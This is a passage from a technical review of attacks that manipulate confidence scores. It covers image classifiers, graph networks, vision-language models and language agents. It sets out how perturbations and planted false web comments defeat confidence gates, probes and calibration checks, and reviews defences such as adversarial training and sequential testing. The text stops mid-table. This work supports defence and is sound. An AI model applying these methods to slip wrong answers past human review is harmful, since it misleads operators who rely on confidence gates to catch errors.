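| DenseNet161 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| VGG16 | 26.5 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 29.8 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 22.4 | 6.4 | 27.9 | 38.1 |
| VGG16 with Monte Carlo dropout | 26.8 | 8.6 | 18.9 | 26.1 |

With the larger limit on ε, the softmax scores and the ensemble ranked answers worse than chance, and Monte Carlo dropout ranked them about as well as chance. Accuracy did not change, apart from slight random variation with dropout. Because ACE shortens its steps to preserve the answer, the average change to the input in these tests was only 0.02 to 0.03.

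The attack affected ResNet50 most, probably because the attacker's own networks were also ResNet50s. The ensemble results support this explanation. When the attacker used networks of other designs against the ensemble, the average error at the larger limit was 29.1% instead of 38.1%.

White-box access made the attack stronger. With ε at only 0.005, EfficientNet got nearly all of its most confident 20% of answers wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate component that learns which answers to reject. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the error rate among the answers it accepted rose from 0.12% to 7.96% in one version and from 0.67% to 8.29% in another.

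The attack on SelectiveNet did more damage when it targeted the ordinary softmax score than when it targeted the rejection component. The same was true of Monte Carlo dropout, except when the changes to the input were very small. An attacker may therefore not need to know how the operator estimates uncertainty.

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that true answers can be hard to obtain, but an attacker could use another accurate model's answers instead, or choose a goal that doesn't depend on the truth. In their example, someone who wants to bankrupt a loan company raises its model's confidence in every approval and lowers it in every rejection. Their results don't show how much of the damage comes from inflated confidence, because lowering the scores of right answers would also disrupt the ranking.

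### Raising confidence alone

Obadinma and colleagues tested the two directions separately. They attacked ResNet-50, an image classifier with the older convolutional design, and a vision transformer, which classifies images using the attention mechanism also found in language models. The images came from CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which show everyday objects, and GTSRB, which shows German traffic signs.

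Their main attack was black-box but needed the classifier's confidence scores as well as its predicted classes. It changes randomly placed squares of the image, queries the classifier, and keeps a change only if confidence moves in the desired direction and the predicted class stays the same. The researchers ran it on 500 test images from each dataset, allowing 1,000 rounds and setting ε to 0.05.

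The overconfidence attack had these effects:

| Classifier and collection | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | After | ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.996 | 0.052 | 0.124 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.992 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.974 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
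| Transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.137 | 0.081 |
| Transformer, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.976 | 0.040 | 0.029 |

Mean confidence rose in every case, which extends ACE's finding to a newer kind of network. Swin-Large, a larger and more recent transformer, rose from a mean confidence of 0.945 to 0.980 on CIFAR-100.

The ResNet got about 12% of the CIFAR-100 images wrong, but its mean confidence after the attack was only 0.004 below certainty. Even if the wrong answers accounted for that whole shortfall, their mean confidence would still be about 0.96, and at least six in ten of them would pass a confidence threshold of 0.90.

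The white-box version was weaker, raising the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 only to 0.951. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the measures they took to keep the answer from changing. This version also used only ten steps. Its figures are therefore not a worst case.

The other three attacks produced much larger calibration errors, mostly by lowering confidence. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack reduced mean confidence to 0.465 and raised ECE to 0.540. The random attack, which picks a random target score for each image, resulted in a mean confidence of 0.514 and an ECE of 0.558.

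The maximum-miscalibration attack gave the highest ECE, 0.606, with a mean confidence of 0.502. Like ACE, it uses the true answers to raise confidence in wrong answers and lower it in right ones. Obadinma and colleagues calculate its theoretical limit for a classifier with accuracy q and K possible answers. The lowest possible score for a top answer is 1/K, so right answers can contribute at most q(1 − 1/K) to ECE. Wrong answers, at a confidence of 1, contribute at most 1 − q. The sum is

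$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{K}$$

For this ResNet the limit is 0.99, but wrong answers can account for only about 0.12 of it. Most of the measured 0.606 must therefore come from the model's lower confidence in right answers.

### When calibration improves during an attack

ECE fell in four of the six tests of the overconfidence attack. In those four, the classifier was underconfident before the attack, meaning its mean confidence was below its accuracy. Raising the scores either closed part of that gap or replaced it with a gap of similar size in the other direction. In the two tests where ECE rose, the classifier was already overconfident.

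An operator who tracks ECE on live cases could therefore see calibration improve during an attack. The signed difference between confidence and accuracy does not reliably reveal an attack either. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, it moved closer to zero, from −0.053 to +0.039.

An attacker who raised confidence only on wrong answers would be even harder to notice. Suppose the transformer's wrong answers, 6.5% of the total, have a mean confidence of 0.60, and the attacker raises it to 0.98. Overall mean confidence would rise from 0.882 to about 0.907. Because that is still below the accuracy of 0.935, the classifier would still look underconfident to the operator, though slightly less than before.

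The attack is also harder to detect from expected calibration error (ECE) when the classifier is accurate. If the attack raises every confidence score to 1, ECE equals the error rate, so a classifier with 3% errors has an ECE of only 0.03 even though the attack has succeeded completely. Obadinma and colleagues note that the attack would do more harm to less accurate models.

### Why raising confidence takes more queries

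Obadinma and colleagues compared how many queries it takes to raise and to lower a classifier's confidence. They selected images with a confidence of about 0.80 or 0.90 and tried to move each score up or down by ten percentage points. Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it in all 12 comparisons.

| Classifier on CIFAR-100 | Starting confidence | Mean queries to lower it | Mean queries to raise it |
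|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.80 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet | 0.90 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Transformer | 0.80 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Transformer | 0.90 | 20.0 | 883.7 |

They do not explain the difference, but the shape of the softmax function probably accounts for part of it. With two options, the difference between the logits is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the confidence score. This difference must grow by 0.81 to raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90, but shrink by only 0.54 to lower it to 0.70. Starting from 0.90, the difference must grow by 2.40 to raise confidence to 0.99, but shrink by only 0.81 to lower it to 0.80. Raising confidence should therefore take about 1.5 times as much effort as lowering it at 0.80, and three times as much at 0.90.

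The ResNet's ratios, 1.5 and 4.3, are fairly close to this. The transformer's are much larger, so something else must also matter. One possible reason is that an attacker can lower confidence by strengthening any one of the 99 other options, but has to suppress all of them to raise it.

Over the full test samples, the comparison reverses. Raising confidence took fewer queries on average in five of six cases, such as 16.0 against 74.3 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. The attack stops once confidence exceeds 0.99, and many images probably started above or very close to that level. The number of queries needed for uncertain answers matters more to an attacker. At a starting confidence of 0.80, a ten-point rise took between 10 and 30 queries on average for the ResNet and between 56 and 324 for the transformer.

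### Why heat maps barely change

Analysts sometimes check a classifier's answer with a heat map that shows which parts of the image contributed most to that answer. Obadinma and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a common method, to compare maps of the same images before and after an attack. They chose images for which the classifier's confidence had changed by at least ten percentage points. The maps hardly differed, especially after overconfidence attacks. The researchers judged this by eye from selected examples and did not measure it over the full test set.

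The researchers suspect that the attack works mainly in the network's final layer, but this is hard to reconcile with how a network operates. The attacker changes only the image, not the final layer's weights, so a different score must come from a different internal representation. In the researchers' own plot of the representation just before the final layer of a network that distinguishes bicycles from trains, the overconfidence attack pushes the two classes further apart.

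Heat maps may fail to reveal overconfidence attacks because software usually rescales each map to its own brightest point, so the map shows where the evidence for an answer is but not how strong it is. An overconfidence attack can strengthen the evidence for the same answer in the same places. An analyst who sees the right object highlighted may then find the inflated score more convincing. Automatic detectors of altered images also caught overconfidence attacks less reliably than ordinary attacks.

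### Adversarial training and compression scaling

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences, but only against the maximum-miscalibration attack. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
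| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Distorting the scores to mislead the attacker's search | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Compression scaling, which the researchers designed, had the lowest expected calibration error after the attack in five of six tests. It moves every confidence score into a narrow band near the top of the scale while mostly preserving their order. If the band consists of the top three of 15 equal bins, every answer gets a score of at least 0.80.

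Compression scaling works in the experiment because the attack mostly lowers the scores of right answers, and the scaling raises them again. Giving every answer a score of 0.88 would reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) even further, to almost zero on this classifier, but the scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Compression scaling can't be expected to help against inflated confidence. It never lowers a high score, and it would raise a wrong answer's score from 0.45 to at least 0.80 even without an attack. An operator could still reject the lowest-ranked answers, as the researchers suggest, but the attack may have moved wrong answers up the ranking. The researchers also suggest that temperature scaling may have an advantage against overconfidence attacks because it lowers scores, but they did not test this.

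Adversarial training is more promising. Developers alter the training images with an attack and train the network to classify them correctly. The evidence that this also protects confidence scores is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tried ACE on an adversarially trained network and concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They examined 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models that resist attacks, and supported their conclusion with a theoretical argument. For a problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, let z be the true probability of an answer and β the furthest an attacker can move the network's probability. Adversarial training then leads the network to report

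$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

which is closer to 0.5 than z is. If β is 0.2, an answer with a true probability of 0.90 gets a score of 0.74, so the attacker has to raise it further to reach a given level. The attacker can add at most β, which takes this answer to 0.94. An answer with a true probability of 0.60 gets 0.56 and can reach only 0.76, so a gate set at 0.90 would still stop it.

The protection depends on β being small and on the operator tolerating an underconfident network. A gate at 0.90 would also send the answer scored 0.74 to a reviewer, although it is right 90% of the time. An operator who rescaled the scores to avoid that extra work would lose part of the protection. Ledda and colleagues note that resistance to changed answers does not obviously imply resistance to inflated confidence, because the highest scores lie far from the decision boundary. They argue that the network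 resists inflated confidence because its scores start lower.

The disagreement with Galil and El-Yaniv may partly come from what each team measured. Ledda and colleagues studied how far an attacker can move the uncertainty of each answer. Galil and El-Yaniv studied the ranking of answers, which small changes can reorder when many right and wrong answers have similar scores. Adversarial training could therefore limit how far any score rises but still let an attacker change the ranking.

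Making a classifier more robust to attack can also make it perform worse. Obadinma and colleagues tested three of the strongest models from RobustBench on CIFAR-100. The attack raised their expected calibration error (ECE) only to between 0.209 and 0.248, but it was already between 0.137 and 0.190 before the attack, and their accuracy was no higher than 69%.

### Attacks on graph networks

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items, called nodes, partly by their links to other nodes. A bank might use one to classify accounts as fraudulent or legitimate from the transactions between them.

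In these experiments, the attacker adds or removes links in a graph. A link either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't change it slightly, as they could a pixel. The basic attack uses white-box access to estimate how much each possible change would affect confidence, makes the most effective one, and repeats this a fixed number of times.

The overconfidence version easily pushed confidence in the existing answer to nearly 1. Lowering confidence was harder because changing a single link could change the classifier's answer for the node, so most of the improvements in *The Confidence Trap* are aimed at lowering confidence without changing the answer. The results confirm that answer-preserving attacks work beyond images. Obadinma and colleagues found that raising confidence was harder than lowering it for images, but these results show that this is not a general rule.

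The paper describes how a fraudster might use the overconfidence attack. If the network already misclassifies the fraudster's account as legitimate, links to highly trusted accounts can increase its confidence in that mistake. A transaction that would have gone to an investigator at a score of 0.60 may then pass without review. The fraudster may need only ordinary transactions to create these links, but choosing the most effective links, as in the experiments, requires knowledge of the bank's model.

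*The Confidence Trap* also concludes that more accurate models, and models with more possible answers, are more vulnerable. Arithmetic supports this for attacks that lower confidence. If every score falls to 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, the gap between accuracy q and confidence is q − 1/K, which grows with both q and K. For attacks that raise every score to 1, the gap is 1 − q, which shrinks as accuracy improves and doesn't depend on K.

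## Experiments on language and vision-language models

Language models and vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures) write their answers one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, while an image classifier picks from a fixed list. No single number produced during the writing measures how likely the finished answer is to be right, so developers have to construct a confidence score. An adversary's options depend on how they construct it.

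### Four ways to read confidence

The first method uses token probabilities. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If it answers "golden retriever" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, developers can multiply these to get 0.72 or average them to get 0.85. The result measures how likely the model was to choose that wording, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A model that splits its probability between "couch" and "sofa" gives each a low score, even when both are correct. The uncertainty backdoor described earlier manipulated probabilities of this kind.

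The second method is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the numbers that represent the picture and text inside the network. Developers collect thousands of the model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark from the hidden states. Only an operator with access to the model's internals can use a probe.

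The third method measures agreement among repeated answers. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer appears. Seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. This method works with text output alone, but it multiplies the computation required. A model that repeats the same mistake every time also gets a perfect score.

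The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. Any user can do this with any model. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply, and nothing forces it to match the token probabilities or the hidden states.

### Reversing confidence without changing the answer

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked the first two kinds of score in four open vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The questions came from three benchmarks. GQA and VQAv2 contain varied questions about photographs, and POPE contains yes-or-no questions. For each model, the researchers used 1,000 questions from each benchmark, half of which the model had answered correctly.

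The researchers tested seven readouts, or ways of computing a score. The first was token probability. Two were probes that read the model's hidden states, one just before the answer begins and the other at its end. Two more measured how stable the answer is when something disturbs the model's internal states. The researchers included the last two as possible defences: a probe coupled to the answer, and a combination of several readouts. The main results did not include stated percentages or agreement among repeated answers.

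The attack changes only the picture, and it changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 of the brightness scale. Like ACE, it uses the model's gradients to lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong ones. The attacker keeps the most damaging picture for which every token of the original answer is still clearly more probable than any alternative, saves it as an ordinary image file and has the model answer again. The researchers exclude the case if the new answer is not byte-identical to the original.

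Only 41 of 12,000 cases failed the last check. By one measure of visual similarity, the alterations changed the pictures about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing would. The researchers concede that a minority of the changes are visible on close inspection.

Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven readouts was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so wrong answers nearly always had higher scores than right ones. The AUROC of individual readouts fell below chance in 83 of 84 cases.

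The attack has such a large effect because it lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones. With the probe that reads the end of the answer, InternVL's right answers on GQA scored an average of 0.33 higher than its wrong ones before the attack. The attack moved scores by an average of 0.30 in the cases where it found a usable change. If a right answer falls by 0.30 and a wrong one rises by 0.30, the wrong one ends up with the higher score unless they started at least 0.60 apart.

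### The one readout that stayed above chance

The exception was the answer-coupled probe for Molmo on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.520. To explain it, Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the comparisons that make up AUROC into two groups. In some pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both answers have the same text, such as "yes". In the others the texts differ. If *w* is the share of pairs with the same text, then

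$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

where each *A* is the AUROC over the pairs concerned. On POPE, about half of Molmo's pairs had the same text (*w* = 0.525). The attack could not move most of those scores far enough to make them overlap, which left an AUROC of 0.567 on these pairs and 0.467 on the rest. Even this result is weak evidence of resistance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.483 to 0.557 and so includes chance.

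### Attacking without knowing the right answers

The researchers also tested a version that relies on the model's original confidence. It treats confident answers as right and lowers their scores, and treats uncertain answers as wrong and raises theirs. AUROC on the two ordinary probes fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, below chance for every model and benchmark. The researchers left the other five readouts out of this test because those readouts had no separate data for setting the threshold between confident and uncertain answers.

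A better confidence score helps this attacker more, because more of the low-scoring answers are wrong. An adversary who wants only false confidence could ignore the confident answers and raise the scores of the uncertain ones, which a gate would otherwise hold back.

### How much of the model's output has to change

Keeping the answer identical fixes only the selected token at each step. The attack could still change the probabilities of all the other tokens, so the lower or higher confidence might reflect a real change in which answers the model was likely to give. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this possibility by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and attacked token probabilities at every step of the answer.

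With a limit of 0.2 nats (the unit of this divergence under natural logarithms), an average of 62% of the attack's effect on the end-of-answer probe survived, and AUROC stayed below chance in all 12 combinations. On Gemma, 83% to 93% of the effect survived, even though its randomly sampled replies differed from the originals no more than two sets of ordinary replies differ from each other. With a stricter limit of 0.05 nats, an average of 36% survived, and only four combinations stayed below chance. These tests used smaller samples of 100 to 150 questions. They suggest that part of the confidence signal depends on fine details of the token probabilities, and that an attacker can change the rest almost independently of the model's replies.

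### What the attack does to a confidence gate

The researchers also built a confidence gate from the combined readout. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures and kept it fixed during the attacks. Pictures designed to attack token probability, which the gate does not use directly, made it accept between 4.4% (Gemma on GQA) and 84.8% (InternVL on POPE) of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. (An appendix gives the 84.8% as a share of all wrong answers, which would mean that the gate accepted about 95% of them in total instead of 86%.) When the attack targeted the gate itself, the range was 22.3% to 89.4%.

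The next table shows the accuracy of accepted answers as percentages, adjusted to how often each model is normally right on each benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | No gate | Gate, no attack | Gate, attack on token probability | Gate, attack on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, GQA | 79.8 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 61.7 |
| InternVL, VQAv2 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 53.1 | 32.4 |
| InternVL, POPE | 89.5 | 96.1 | 65.4 | 42.8 |
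| Molmo, GQA | 83.2 | 96.4 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| Molmo, VQAv2 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| Molmo, POPE | 88.1 | 97.3 | 94.4 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA, GQA | 85.9 | 97.3 | 82.0 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 78.4 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 87.8 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma, GQA | 75.2 | 93.8 | 90.1 | 56.5 |
| Gemma, VQAv2 | 71.4 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemma, POPE | 85.5 | 96.9 | 90.9 | 43.7 |

Under the attack on token probability, the gate did worse than accepting every answer in eight of the 12 combinations. Under the attack aimed at the gate, it did worse in all 12. The condition for this is simple. If the model is right a fraction *a* of the time, and the gate accepts a share *T* of right answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, then

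$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

This is lower than *a* exactly when *F* is greater than *T*, so a gate does harm whenever it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, however accurate the model is.

The attack lowers confidence in right answers as well as raising it in wrong ones, so part of the damage comes from right answers that the gate now rejects. The size of that part can be estimated from the published figures for InternVL on POPE. Before the attack, the gate accepted about 29% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the attacker had only raised the scores of wrong answers, the accuracy of accepted answers would have fallen from 96.1% to between 72% and 74%. It actually fell to 65.4%. Inflated confidence in wrong answers therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in this case, and would by itself have made using the gate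 worse than having no gate.

### Why probes trained to resist the attack became less useful

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then tried to train probes whose output the attack could not change. They attacked the model during training, and penalised a probe in proportion to how far its output changed when the picture changed but the answer did not. A heavier penalty made the probe more stable, but the probe performed worse when there was no attack. For Gemma on POPE, the probe's AUROC with the lightest penalty was 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 under attack. With the heaviest penalty, the figures were 0.629 and 0.385.

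The simplest kind of probe shows why. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *w · h*. Let *d* be the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, and let *δ* be the change the attack causes. The probe is informative if *w · d* is large and robust if *w · δ* is small. If the attack shifts the hidden state along the same direction that separates right from wrong answers, then *δ* is roughly a multiple of *d*, and any choice of weights that shrinks one product also shrinks the other. The probe can't change the hidden states, so it can only become robust by giving little weight to the directions the attack uses.

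Another experiment supports this account. The researchers left the picture unchanged and added the attack's typical shift directly to the model's hidden states. The end-of-answer probe's score fell by between 0.15 and 0.51, depending on the model. A random shift of the same size changed the score much less, with results ranging from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.04.

Before training the probes, the researchers set two criteria for success: an AUROC above 0.55 under attack, and an AUROC without an attack that was higher than the answer's text alone could give. No probe met both criteria. The closest, for LLaVA on POPE, reached an AUROC of 0.536 under attack.

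All of these probes read a fixed model. In adversarial training of image classifiers, developers retrain the whole network, which can change the internal representation itself, but the study did not try this. Eleven of the 12 combinations also used a weaker attack in training than in testing, so training against stronger attacks might work better. The results are therefore stronger evidence against attaching a more robust probe to an existing model than against the possibility of any robust score.

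### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs white-box access to the model that answers the question, and control of the picture. The attacker also has to compute a new change for every picture, because the researchers found no single change that works on all of them. Changes computed for one model had little effect on another. These requirements make the attack harder than the black-box attacks on image classifiers, which worked through other networks or queries. The realistic target is an operator who runs a publicly available model, since an attacker can download the same model and prepare pictures in advance. A separate verifier model, or re-encoding the image on arrival, can hinder an attacker who has not adapted to that defense.

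Longer answers also protected some models. Prompts elicited answers of roughly 90 tokens from three of the models, while Molmo writes longer answers by default. Only about 3% of the attack's steps left a long answer unchanged. Token probability still fell below chance for all four models, though it was already a poor guide before the attack (an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.63). The two ordinary probes fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 for Gemma and Molmo but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 for InternVL and LLaVA. None of model size, design, answer length or original signal strength explains which models resisted, so an operator can't yet predict from a model's description whether its probes will still work on long answers.

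### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu, who had helped develop the calibration attacks on image classifiers, later attacked the confidence percentages that language models write in their replies. The attacks in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) needed no access to the model's internals, because the attacker could see from the percentage in the reply whether a change had worked. Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and confirmed some results on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

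The researchers asked the model for its confidence in four ways: as a percentage given immediately with the answer, as a percentage given after reasoning, as a percentage for each step of its reasoning, and as the average percentage over three answers. They then used six optimised attacks to search for changes to the text that would move the stated confidence. All six lower it, whereas plain requests added to the user's question without optimisation can raise or lower it.

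| Attack | Direction | Average change in percentage points | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing important words with synonyms | Lowers | −5.8 | 22% |
| Misspelling or replacing important words | Lowers | −7.3 | 27% |
| Replacing, swapping or removing words | Lowers | −7.6 | 42% |
| Adding common typing errors | Lowers | −7.5 | 47% |
| Adding an optimised string of words to the system's instructions | Lowers | Llama −10.3, GPT-3.5 −1.6 | Llama 56%, GPT-3.5 7% |
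| Adding an optimised natural sentence to those instructions | Lowers | Llama −3.4, GPT-3.5 −6.7 | Llama 7%, GPT-3.5 7% |
| Plainly asking for low confidence | Lowers | Llama −38, GPT-3.5 −52 | Llama 72%, GPT-3.5 8% |
| Plainly asking for high, full or excessive confidence | Mostly raises | Llama +7, GPT-3.5 +7 | Llama 75%, GPT-3.5 15% |

The first four rows average the results for both models, and the last two average the published results over the four ways of asking. None of these attacks preserves the answer, and the search in the first four stops as soon as the answer changes. The results therefore don't isolate the effect on confidence the way the attack on vision-language models does.

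Obadinma and Zhu expect that attacks could also raise stated confidence, but with less room to do so because the models' stated confidence is already high. GPT-3.5 usually stated more than 90%, except with the method that asks for a percentage at each step, where its mean was 69%. With a plain request for complete confidence, its mean was above 97% for every method, including this one. A gate set at 95% would then accept nearly everything, though an operator who looked at the distribution of scores would notice. The study did not test attacks that raise confidence in only a few chosen answers.

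Averaging three answers did not protect the stated confidence. In all six comparisons using synonyms, the averaged confidence fell further than the confidence from a single reasoned answer. The search may explain part of this, because repeated answers vary at random and an attacker who keeps whichever wording gives the lowest confidence will sometimes keep one that was low by chance. The experiment averaged stated percentages instead of counting how often the answers agreed, so it provides little evidence about agreement as a confidence score.

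One of Obadinma and Zhu's control tests bears more directly on false confidence than their attacks do. They gave the models 137 film reviews, both in the original and in versions that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers. When Llama-3-8B answered directly, its accuracy fell from 62% to 42%, but its mean stated confidence fell only from 74% to 71%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86%, and its confidence from 93% to 90%. In another test, they deleted words from the questions in order of importance, and average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the words gone. An adversary can therefore produce overconfidence by making a model's answers less accurate, because its stated confidence falls much less than its accuracy.

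### False evidence and confident errors

The web comments that Li and colleagues planted have the same effect on models that return probabilities. Their experiment used 1,440 synthetic tasks in which a model reads records on a web page and clicks a button. One task shows that A is 2 and B is 3 and asks whether A is greater than B. The researchers wrote two false comments for each task. The first gives a wrong result, in this example that A is greater. The second gives a wrong meaning for the records that implies the same result, in this example that A and B stand for −2 and −3. The original records stay on the page in both cases.

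The table gives accuracy and then mean confidence, as percentages.

| Model | No false comment | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.79 / 92.99 | 36.81 / 83.37 | 36.60 / 75.99 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.46 / 95.37 | 80.49 / 86.47 | 27.15 / 79.87 |
| Luna Decisions | 78.96 / 76.61 | 33.75 / 79.35 | 45.00 / 54.79 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.61 / 90.36 | 42.99 / 89.29 | 40.35 / 78.96 |

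Mean confidence rose in only one of the eight attacked conditions, Luna Decisions with false conclusions. In the other seven, it fell by less than accuracy did. Jev 1.13 was slightly underconfident before the attack. With false evidence, it was right on 36.60% of tasks but had a mean confidence of 75.99%, which made it overconfident by 39 percentage points.

A confidence gate at 0.8 would have stopped only some of these errors. Jev 1.13 originally got 1,365 tasks right. False evidence made 867 of those answers wrong, and 582 of the 867 (67%) had a confidence of at least 0.8. With false conclusions, 75% of the new errors did. In two of the eight conditions, most of the new errors fell below 0.8. One was Luna Decisions with false evidence, where mean confidence dropped by more than 20 points.

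False conclusions worked better on hard tasks, where the model could not easily check the claim. False evidence worked better on easy tasks, because the model could reliably calculate the wrong result from the wrong premise. The second pattern helps to explain the high confidence scores, which were reasonable given the false evidence the model had accepted. If A really were −2 and B really were −3, its answer would be right.

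A false comment changes the model's answer, so the score applies to a new, wrong answer, whereas the attack on vision-language models changes only the score and leaves the answer and its chance of being right the same. An operator who suspects a particular document can often tell the two apart by running the case again without it. If the answer changes, the document influenced the conclusion. If the answer stays the same and the score drops, the document was raising the score. Recalibrating the scores might help with general overconfidence, but it can't identify which source is false.

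When a model has already reached a wrong answer with low confidence, a planted false comment that agrees with the answer might raise the confidence score without changing the answer. The experiment does not clearly measure this effect, because its paired comparison covers only tasks that the models originally answered correctly.

Telling the models how to treat outside comments had mixed results. An instruction to ignore them reduced the attack's success rate against Jev 1.13 from 62% to 10%, but an agent can't follow that instruction if it has to summarise the discussion. An instruction to weigh comments cautiously against the records made false conclusions less effective against all four models, but made false evidence more effective against three of them. The success rate of false evidence against Jev 1.13 rose from 61% to 67%.

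Brief reasoning helped more. On 48 of the tasks, with the cautious instruction in place, Luna Decisions answered 38.54% of the attacked versions correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model but can reason before it answers, got 95.83% right after an average of 28 reasoning tokens. Its average response time was 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for Luna Decisions. These results measure only accuracy, so an operator would still have to check whether the remaining errors carry high confidence.

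## What theory says about bounding and detecting inflated confidence

An operator cannot determine from confidence scores alone whether an analytic's errors carry high confidence, because the scores do not show which answers are wrong. Suppose two analytics give every answer a score of 0.95, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. Their score logs are identical, so no calculation on the logs can distinguish the calibrated analytic from the overconfident one.

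*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a classifier answers "1" to every input with a confidence of 0.5. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 whether the true label is always 1, making every answer right, or always 0, making every answer wrong, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction.

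### Comparing scores with past scores

An operator without labels can still make an assumption about the outcomes, usually that the analytic was calibrated in the past and that the kind of cases has not changed. Under that assumption, a shift in the scores is a warning. If 62% of answers used to pass a confidence gate and 72% pass this month, the operator should investigate, though an easier batch of cases could also explain the rise.

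An attacker can defeat this comparison by swapping scores among cases. In the earlier example of a confidence gate, 20 of the 620 accepted answers were wrong, as were 180 of the 380 sent to a reviewer. Suppose the attacker swaps the scores of 100 wrong answers sent to the reviewer with those of 100 right answers above the gate. The distribution of scores doesn't change, so mean confidence still equals overall accuracy. But the accepted answers now include 120 errors, and their accuracy has fallen from 96.8% to 80.6%.

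This attacker needs a fair idea of which answers are right and enough control to move each score to a chosen value. Half of the attack consists of lowering confidence. An attacker who only raises scores cannot keep the distribution fixed, because the mean rises, but if the attack affects few cases, the rise may be smaller than ordinary month-to-month variation.

### How many labelled outcomes expose inflation

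Labels settle the question, but they cost money and expert time. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that keeps their number low by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a tool claims to be right 95% of the time, and the operator suspects that the true figure is 80%. The operator labels randomly chosen answers one at a time and keeps a running total that starts at zero:

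1. For each right answer, add ln(0.80/0.95), which is −0.172.
2. For each wrong answer, add ln(0.20/0.05), which is 1.386.
3. If the total reaches 2.944, conclude that the confidence is inflated. If it reaches −2.944, accept the tool's claim.

The boundary is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the rates of false alarms and missed inflation at about 5% each. Three errors among the first ten answers are enough to reject the claim, and 18 correct answers in a row are enough to accept it.

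If the tool really is right 80% of the time, each case moves the total up by 0.140 on average. The total ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so its average final value is 0.9 × 2.944, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.140 gives about 19 cases. In general, for a claimed accuracy p₀ and a true accuracy p₁,

$$E[N] \approx \frac{0.9 \ln 19}{p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}}$$

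The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two accuracies. The formula slightly understates the number of cases because the last case usually carries the total past the boundary.

| True accuracy of a tool that claims 95% | Average cases needed to expose it | Average cases needed to clear an honest tool in the same test |
|---|---|---|
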